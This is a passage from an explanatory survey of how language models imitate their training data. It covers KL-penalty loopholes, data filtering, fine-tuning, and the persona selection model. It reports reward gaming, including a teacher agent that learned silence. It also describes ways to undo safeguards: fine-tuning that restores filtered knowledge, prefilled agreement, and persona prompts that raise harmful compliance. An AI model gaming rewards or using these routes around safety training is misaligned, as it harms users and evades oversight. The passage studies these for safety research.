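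These people are unusual but real, and opinions are easier to imitate than expertise. The results therefore suggest that a model drifts toward stereotypes, not that it is unable to combine the traits. A model asked to play a malicious scientist might produce a film villain with unconvincing science. That would be reassuring unless the user could get the science from the same model with a different prompt.

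For such a character, "a human would do it" is ambiguous. If it means that some actual person would do it, it is probably false, and the disposition ceiling should rule the act out. If it means that a person with both traits would do it, it may well be true, but there is nobody to observe. If it is enough for each trait to be human, almost anything qualifies. Adding a third trait that one person in 1,000 has would lower the expected number of people with all three to 0.00008, although every trait would still be human.

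Only the behavior of actual people sets a limit that anyone could check, and a model can exceed that limit by combining one person's motive with another's expertise.

### Asking for more skill than the data contains

Researchers have used games and simulated robot tasks to test requests that go beyond the data. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes an imitator that learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labeled with the total reward still to come, or *return*. The user enters a desired return, and the imitator predicts the actions that would go with it. Ideally, as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) explains, this gives a different policy for each return a user might request.

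The system's returns closely followed those the researchers requested. In a few Atari games, such as Seaquest, it beat the best recorded attempt when they asked for a higher score. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training does not constrain behavior when the requested return is far above anything in the data.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a simple case in which asking a model for a better result than any in its data fails. The task has two steps and a best possible return of 2, but in the recorded attempts, both possible first actions led to a return of 1. When a user asks for 2, the model relies on what it learned from attempts that returned 1, and nothing in those attempts favors the better action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the method to behavioral cloning and notes that both depend on what the dataset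 covers.

Asking a model for a high reward can also make it imitate people who were just lucky. Suppose one option always yields 60, while another yields 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model asked for 100 will imitate the gamblers who won, although their gamble yields only 10 on average.

Chess programs that take a player's rating as input face a similar problem. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games and tested it against people on Lichess. When set to match its opponents' skill, Allie performed at a rating of 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. It fell short at the higher level even though its training data included players that good. Strong players look several moves ahead, but the game record contains only the moves they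 chose.

Allie reached a rating of 2528 against the strongest group when it also searched ahead, spending more time where it predicted a human would think longer. It had learned how to judge positions from human games alone, but the search favored moves that seemed likely to win, so this version no longer relied only on imitation.

Newer programs accept ratings far above any human's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy, higher than earlier programs. Maia-3 represents each rating as a point on a line between two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for an "engine-level" rating of 5000. The strongest humans are rated near 3000. A user could request 4000, but no human game shows how a person with that rating would play.

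The rating setting seems to work gradually within the human range. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised Maia-3's rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At every step, the network relied slightly more on its later layers to evaluate forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. This doesn't establish that the trend continues past the best human players.

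A prompt outside the training data can have the opposite of its intended effect. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, added text prompts to a strong chess engine's network and trained the combination on human games. The data contained no ratings below 600. When they prompted the program to imitate players far weaker than that, it partly went back to playing better moves, probably because of the strong network underneath.

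Imitating a weak player also leaves much of a model's knowledge intact. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which the older program Maia-2 blundered when imitating low-rated players but found the best move when imitating high-rated ones. Simple readouts of its internal state detected 172 chess concepts about equally well at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The character a prompt requests is therefore a poor guide to the abilities that a little more training could bring out.

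A situation can also be new without demanding more skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without a check (an attack on the king that a player must answer at once). When shown the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

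But the models hadn't fully learned that they had to respond to the check. When a knight gave check, the smallest model put only 57% of its probability on legal moves. Its ability to predict which legal move a person would choose carried over to the new situation much better than its ability to apply the rule that made the situation different.

### A reward-seeker held close to an imitator

A pure imitator that is unsure what to do in a new situation usually does something fairly ordinary. A system trained by reinforcement learning might instead look for the most rewarding behavior that the imitator hasn't ruled out. Developers commonly try to prevent this by penalizing the system for moving away from the imitator, which serves as its base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why this penalty may fail in unprecedented situations.

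The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent π and a base model β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / β(a))

summed over all the actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. An agent that always does something the base model would do once in 22,026 times has a divergence of 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026. If the base model gives an action zero probability, the divergence is infinite, so an agent with any finite limit can never take that action.

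This would be strong protection if the base model were a perfect copy of trusted people. But an imitator with limited data has to assign some probability to acts those people would never commit. If it gives one such act a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that commits the act at that rate has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap gives an agent a lot of freedom in new situations. Their imitator considers every possible computer program as a model of the demonstrator and gives simpler programs more weight. Any of these models can be copied and modified so that the copy behaves identically until some event E, then seeks the highest reward. Until E happens, no data can lower the copy's weight relative to the original's, because both make the same predictions. If the change adds 40 bits to the program, the copy keeps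 at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of the original's weight, or about one trillionth. Once E happens, an agent can behave like the copy, and the copy's low weight adds to the agent's divergence from the imitator only once.

Formally, let v be any value below the highest the agent could achieve. When an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

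Here ξ is the imitator, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the agent's goal, d is a small constant, and vξ in the last term is v multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. If the terms in brackets add up to 40 bits, the limit is about 58 nats for the agent's whole remaining lifetime, which over a million actions is less than 0.0001 nats per action on average.

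The formula doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behave, so it holds even if none of them would ever do what the agent does. More data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly over time than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a person's life, in which simple things still happen for the first time after many years. They also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

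No computer could run the imitator in this proof, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real model. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent based on Mixtral, an open base model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. A second copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

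The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and each silence made further silence more likely. With 20 nats, the agent could establish this pattern early and continue it using almost no more nats. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent had only moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

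Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, so the agent was probably further from human teachers than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can exploit simple patterns an imitator hasn't ruled out. But the agent did this without anything unprecedented happening first, and a silent teacher is much less harmful than the catastrophe the theorem allows.

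In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader objected that an agent that can work out what earns reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behavior would be. Another replied that reward may generalize further, because people would recognize a cure for malaria as a success even if it involved steps they would never have thought of taking. This reply seems right for goals that are easy to recognize. It also explains the drawback of keeping an agent strictly close to human behavior, which would rule out some of the strange steps that lead to cures.

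The proposed alternative is "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do". It replaces the ordinary imitator with the cautious one described earlier, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to an action. Suppose three equally weighted models assign an act probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, and the second is correct. The ordinary imitator averages them to about 1 in 3,000, so an agent that always commits the act would diverge from it by 8 nats. The same agent would diverge from the real demonstrator by 13.8 nats and from the cautious imitator by 20.7. A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow this behavior if divergence were measured from the ordinary imitator, but not if it were measured from the cautious one.

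Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator, as long as the correct model remains among the plausible ones. In a new situation, the plausible models tend to make different predictions, so the agent often has to stop and ask a person for help. What that person does is better evidence than any guess about what a person would do. But nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for language models, and this approach could make an agent less capable than it could otherwise be.

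The rule also gives little protection when the demonstrator is the earlier crowd of a million. A perfect copy of that crowd commits the harmful act 5 times in a million, but an agent could commit it every time and diverge from that copy by only 12.2 nats.

### Working as thousands of copies

Everyday use of a chatbot is an unprecedented situation too. No author has held thousands of conversations at once with no information passing between them. Even the first date after the training data ends would count as a simple new event in the theorem.

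Hubinger and colleagues discuss running a company by having a model continue an interview with a successful chief executive, such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers were being used to run a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. It isn't clear what he would do next, because the real Gates has never been in that position and his writing gives little evidence about it.

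Copies of a model can also fail together. If each of ten million sessions independently has a one-in-a-million chance of imitating a malign author, about ten will do so. If the same hidden fact decides the outcome for every copy, the expected number is still ten, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all ten million sessions imitate a malign author, and otherwise none do.

Copying can make a decent human decision harmful. A clerk who bends a rule for a customer with a sad story does it once, and may become suspicious on hearing the same story again. A model that imitates the clerk's first decision will make it in every conversation where the story appears, and people will soon learn to tell it. A developer could say in the prompt that thousands of copies are making the same choice. But no clerk has ever worked under that condition, and much of what people have written about minds with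 thousands of copies is science fiction.

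## Removing harmful text before training

A prompt can make a model imitate the worst of its demonstrators, so developers might try deleting those people's writing before training. If a developer removed everything written by the ten malicious people in the earlier example, no context could make an ideal imitator commit the harmful act.

Deciding what counts as harmful text is difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, published its own books and magazines. Journalists, judges and historians have since written extensively about it, and the chemistry it relied on came from scientists unconnected to the cult. Deleting the cult's own writing takes people who wanted mass death out of the training mixture. Deleting those later accounts as well removes descriptions from which a model could work out what such people are like. Deleting only the chemistry leaves the motive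 in place but makes it harder to act on. So far, filters have worked much better on technical knowledge than on motives.

### Word lists and classifiers

Web datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so programs have to do the filtering. The simplest programs search for words on a list. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't distinguish a threat from a court transcript that quotes it. A *classifier*, a small model trained on labeled examples to score how harmful a text is, can take the surrounding words into account. It needs more computation, so some developers run it only on documents that a word list has flagged.

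Both methods miss some harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters based on swearwords or web addresses overlook subtler harm, which would include a polite essay arguing that some group deserves fewer rights. A model can also learn from harmful passages in otherwise harmless documents, just as GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

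Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, leaving 50 harmful ones. This cuts the weight of malicious authors about 20-fold, but the maximum stays the same if any of the worst authors remain, as in the earlier example.

Rathi and Radford tried to catch short passages by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After document filtering, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. After token filtering, it only matched an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, even though the classifier used to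 select tokens disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of them. But they caution that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### A model that never learned the biology

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related topics that are harmless in themselves. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on those topics. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, and the researchers deleted them all, removing about 8.4% of the main training text. For the final stage of training, they also tried a milder version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents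 and kept about half.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, where random guessing should score 25%, so they used a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

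Anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded, so the researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the flagged topics. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it. The same text had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

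O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it for longer would cost little more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

Later results make this protection look more temporary. Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of what the models had read in pretraining. They removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they restored the missing text, the model made up half of the difference after reading only about a fiftieth as much as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their smaller experiments, models that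 were better at everything else relearned a missing skill from less data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that developers' filtering can be reversed at relatively low cost.

A developer can make relearning harder by filtering out harmful text and also occasionally training the model to predict such text badly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on medical text in *DETER*. To restore the medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

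Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract first. These models still understood ordinary biology and could follow a technical passage. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

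This failure matters less if the user has to find the passage, because someone who already has the passage gains little from the model. It matters more for an agent that can search the web by itself, because the agent may not need to remember a fact it can look up.

### What the laboratories have said

OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of its open-weight models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used filtering to reduce a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance, while preserving its useful abilities. Other developers have done less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and adult content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

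It is hard to judge how well any of this works in commercial models. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit group behind much of that research, no developer that reports filtering has described its methods, how much text it removed or the precise effect. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

A filter also gives every user the same model, but a vaccine laboratory may need knowledge that the public shouldn't have. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (July 2026) describes a possible solution called GRAM, which adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology neurons can learn from it, and a developer can later delete them. In tests on models from 50 million to five billion parameters, deleting a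 group worked about as well as filtering out the subject. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of these methods target knowledge. For hateful and abusive language, removing the text can make the problem harder to fix later.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, from 0% to 25%. They took the 4chan posts from the dataset Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts, many of them about minorities, and used an automatic tool to score the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100.

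As the mixture formula predicts, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic by default, at least up to a share of 20%. But methods for reducing toxicity also worked better on them. The most effective was *steering*, which finds a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10%, the share that worked best.

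| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues think this happens because a network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for. A rare concept tends to share its direction with unrelated ones, so suppressing it disrupts them too. More examples give the concept a more distinct direction. They tested this on a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its overlap with the others fell. In the full-size models, simple readouts also detected toxicity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan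 text.

Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6, but it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23). Weak steering is better evidence, because it lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model still scored 19.8 after strong steering had raised its loss to 2.88.

The benefit also depends on who controls the model. A company that steers its own chatbot would do better with some toxic text in the training data, but someone who downloads the same model and turns off the steering gets the version that scored 49.5.

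### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues found a similar problem when they filtered for safety in general. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections, and then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. After that, almost no harmful requests succeeded with any of the models. Differences between the models appeared only after further fine-tuning on school math problems, which undid much of the safety training.

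| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus conversations refusing the worst requests | 25.1% |
| Plus articles explaining why such things are wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers in harmful text | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it couldn't learn how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The selection may also have removed useful variety. A difference of five points between two small models isn't strong evidence by itself, and the improvements from adding text are much larger.

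A language model made the rewritten text by turning harmful pages into lessons, stories and conversations. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This keeps the history but replaces the original author's account with a disapproving one written by the model.

The warning markers work more like conditioning. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special token throughout harmful passages and never in safe ones, which in effect labeled the harmful authors. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to that token. The model has still learned from the harmful authors, but the developer has a convenient way to reduce their influence on its output.

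Other results favor adding text over removing it. Tice and colleagues found that, for text about AI, adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large, well-trained models even benefit from text that quality filters would reject. But none of this makes a model safe from someone determined to misuse it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, the filtered ones didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts full of bad examples could still cause harmful behavior in them.

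### What a model can work out from the rest

Even a perfect filter for malicious authors would leave in text by people who write about them. Suppose it removes the ten malicious people from the million but keeps 1,000 novelists, who sometimes write in a killer's voice. A malicious author is a million times more likely than an ordinary one to write a certain context, and a novelist is 10,000 times more likely. In that context, a malicious author continues with the harmful text 50% of the time, and a novelist 40%. An ideal imitator would produce that text 43% of the time before filtering and 36% afterward. In a neutral context, where the novelists write like everyone else, the filter would reduce the rate from 5 in a million to zero.

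The model in this example doesn't need to infer anything, because the novelists write the harmful text themselves. A real model might also build a character from scattered descriptions, such as the motive in a court report and the manner of speaking in a biography. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the best demonstration that models can combine scattered clues, is about geography. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No document named the city, but the model could often identify it as Paris and say what people eat there.

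That experiment used fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, so it doesn't establish that a model would do the same with a few hints spread across the web. The ability was also unreliable, especially in smaller models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites further evidence for it, including models that can describe the behavior they are being trained to adopt, while the title of *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) suggests a less optimistic view. *Deep Ignorance* also provides evidence against the ability. Its filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology but apparently couldn't work out the missing facts, since they scored no better than chance on the harder test.

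Marosi and Antal's chess models, trained without any examples of check, came closer to recovering something their data left out. The researchers tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The largest model preferred the legal move in both positions 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the smallest and 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. The models had learned much of the rule about check from the rest of chess, and the larger ones had learned more of it.

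A skill can also be almost absent from a model's output and still be easy to restore. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a model on molecules written as text, but did not train it to predict the symbol that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.04%, which rose to 36% after two training steps with the missing examples restored. The symbols had remained in the model's input throughout, so removing them entirely might have made the skill harder to restore.

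Motives are probably easier to recover than city names or chess rules, because writers explain them at length. A novel may spend a chapter on why a character wants revenge. Claude's talk of secretly making paperclips also suggests that a model can learn a goal from descriptions alone. But nobody appears to have tested this directly by removing everything violent extremists wrote from the training data, keeping the histories and trial reports, and seeing how convincingly the model could continue an extremist's diary.

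### Why knowledge is easier to remove than a motive

O'Brien and colleagues have a hypothesis for why filtering worked for biology after failing for toxicity. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents keeps a model from learning the facts. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

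Rathi and Radford's experiments on refusal fit this explanation. They trained their models with little medical knowledge to refuse medical questions. The ones filtered by token removal learned to refuse about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the task was easy because medical words were unfamiliar to these models. Abusive messages consist mostly of familiar words, so a model trained without abusive text couldn't recognize them in the same way.

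Prompts make the difference larger. A user can supply a motive in one sentence by telling the model to write as someone who hates his neighbors, but supplying missing technical knowledge takes pages of accurate detail that the user has to find first. Filtering out technical knowledge can therefore lower the capability ceiling, provided the knowledge is specialized enough to remove and the model has no web access and isn't retrained. Filtering out text by malicious people mainly changes the model's default behavior, because a prompt can bring back a similar character from what everyone else has written about them.

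Many harmful acts don't require specialized knowledge. A model that can write a convincing invoice can also write a fake one, and no filter could remove that ability without also removing ordinary business letters.

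## Fine-tuning on a small group of vetted demonstrators

No filter removes everyone a model shouldn't imitate, so developers also try to outweigh the crowd's influence by fine-tuning on examples from a few people they have chosen. If those examples completely replaced the crowd's influence, the disposition ceiling would depend on the worst of the chosen people, whom the developer could interview.

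But each member of a small group has much more influence, so the vetting has to be very good. Suppose one of 40 equally weighted demonstrators would commit the harmful act described earlier half the time. In a neutral context, an imitator of those 40 people would commit it 1.25% of the time, 2,500 times as often as an imitator of the earlier group of a million people, ten of them malicious.

### Forty contractors

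*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI chose people who did well on a test of recognizing harmful text and responding to sensitive requests. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), 53% of the contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, 75% were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI did not publish this information for GPT-4.

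The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to other prompts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. This last step can lead a model to write better answers than the contractors could, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could produce.

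Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included good examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had, but both groups came from the same hiring agencies.

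Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name several groups besides the contractors. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases. Customers supplied many of the prompts, and OpenAI had started its customer waiting list with its own employees. The demonstrators were therefore doing a paid job the way their employer wanted it done. During training, OpenAI wanted them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful.

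When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The contractors had taught the model to follow instructions, which made it easier to get the model to write like the worst of the people whose text it was trained on.

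### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used far less data and no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples: 400 answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 200 answers they wrote themselves, and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

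Most of the demonstrators were therefore strangers to the researchers, who vetted the text but knew little about the people who wrote it. From Stack Exchange, they took highly rated answers and dropped any that were too short, too long or written in the first person. These filters did not assess the writer's character, so a clear answer from a cruel person would have passed.

Human judges rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format, of those it already knows, to use with users.

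The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly one two-millionth of the 1.4 trillion tokens in LLaMa's pretraining. Mixed into the pretraining text, they would have barely changed the average. Their influence must come from how fine-tuning uses them, including training on them last and repeating each one several times.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the user only implied the intent.

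### Does fine-tuning only select a style?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supports the hypothesis. It compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the two agreed on the most likely token at most positions. A fixed prompt, without any training, closed much of the gap in quality.

Two kinds of model can agree on most tokens and still differ in an important way. A refusal and a harmful answer may diverge at the first word, and either kind of model will then usually continue whichever one it has started. Marks and colleagues mention a common attack that exploits this by starting the assistant's reply with an agreement to help.

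The hypothesis fits the evidence on skills less well. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a model fine-tuned on 1,000 math problems was much better at math than one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. The same was true of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting results from other researchers. In one experiment, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training adds little. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

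Part of the disagreement is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never clearly defined, and proposes measuring the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. Pretraining makes strong performance reachable, and post-training makes the necessary program much shorter. By this measure, a base model can have an ability that is still hard to use.

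*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that sufficiently good demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself. A small group of experts could then raise the capability ceiling. But being polite or declining to help with a crime takes no rare skill, and the crowd's writing already contains many examples of both, so the hypothesis is more plausible for conduct than for skills such as chess.

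### Choosing a character

The persona selection model extends this idea from formats to characters. In this model, post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter summary, *persona selection model*, describes the user as talking to a character in a story that the AI generates.

On this view, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Training on a reply should make the model give more weight to characters who would have written it. Suppose a base model starts with three candidates for the Assistant: a careful adviser (20%), a careless forum poster (79%) and a con artist (1%) who gives good ordinary advice to win people's trust. The developer fine-tunes it on ten good answers to ordinary questions. The adviser and the con artist are each twice as likely as the poster to give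 any one of these answers. An eleventh example shows the Assistant refusing to help with a fraud. The adviser would always refuse, the poster half the time and the con artist one time in ten.

| Evidence so far | Adviser | Poster | Con artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| Ten good ordinary answers | 94.9% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| The same ten and one refusal | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The ten ordinary answers make the con artist nearly five times more likely, because they rule out the poster but don't distinguish the con artist from the adviser. One example of the right kind does more to separate those two than all ten. If the model worked this way, vetted demonstrators would need to show what they do when tempted, and LIMA had only 13 examples that came close. A few bad examples could also shift a model's character in unrelated situations, which the insecure-code experiments tested.

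Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as evidence. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains, and they describe a range of views. On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other extreme is the view that the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. This view is illustrated by a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. The RLHF Book traces the drawing to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

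On an intermediate view, the model also has a simple *router* that chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive the user even though no character was lying, and vetting the Assistant's character wouldn't reveal the deception.

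### The other characters remain

If post-training only selects a character, the other characters should still be in the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for them in three downloadable models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's default assistant. The researchers defined the *Assistant axis* as the direction from the average role to that default.

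They then took the axis from post-trained models and pushed two base models along it. When the models completed "My job is to", they described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often. The Assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its character from helpful people in the pretraining text.

Other studies find that such representations come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as "evil" appeared early in the pretraining of a seven-billion-parameter model and stayed stable. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple readouts detected emotional content equally well in base models and their fine-tuned versions.

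The selected character also isn't very stable. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI as the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to manipulate them. In one conversation with a distressed simulated user, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

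Deliberate attempts to get harmful answers worked much better. With no special prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. When the prompt assigned them a character likely to comply, the rate was between 65% and 89%. Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), because the new character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

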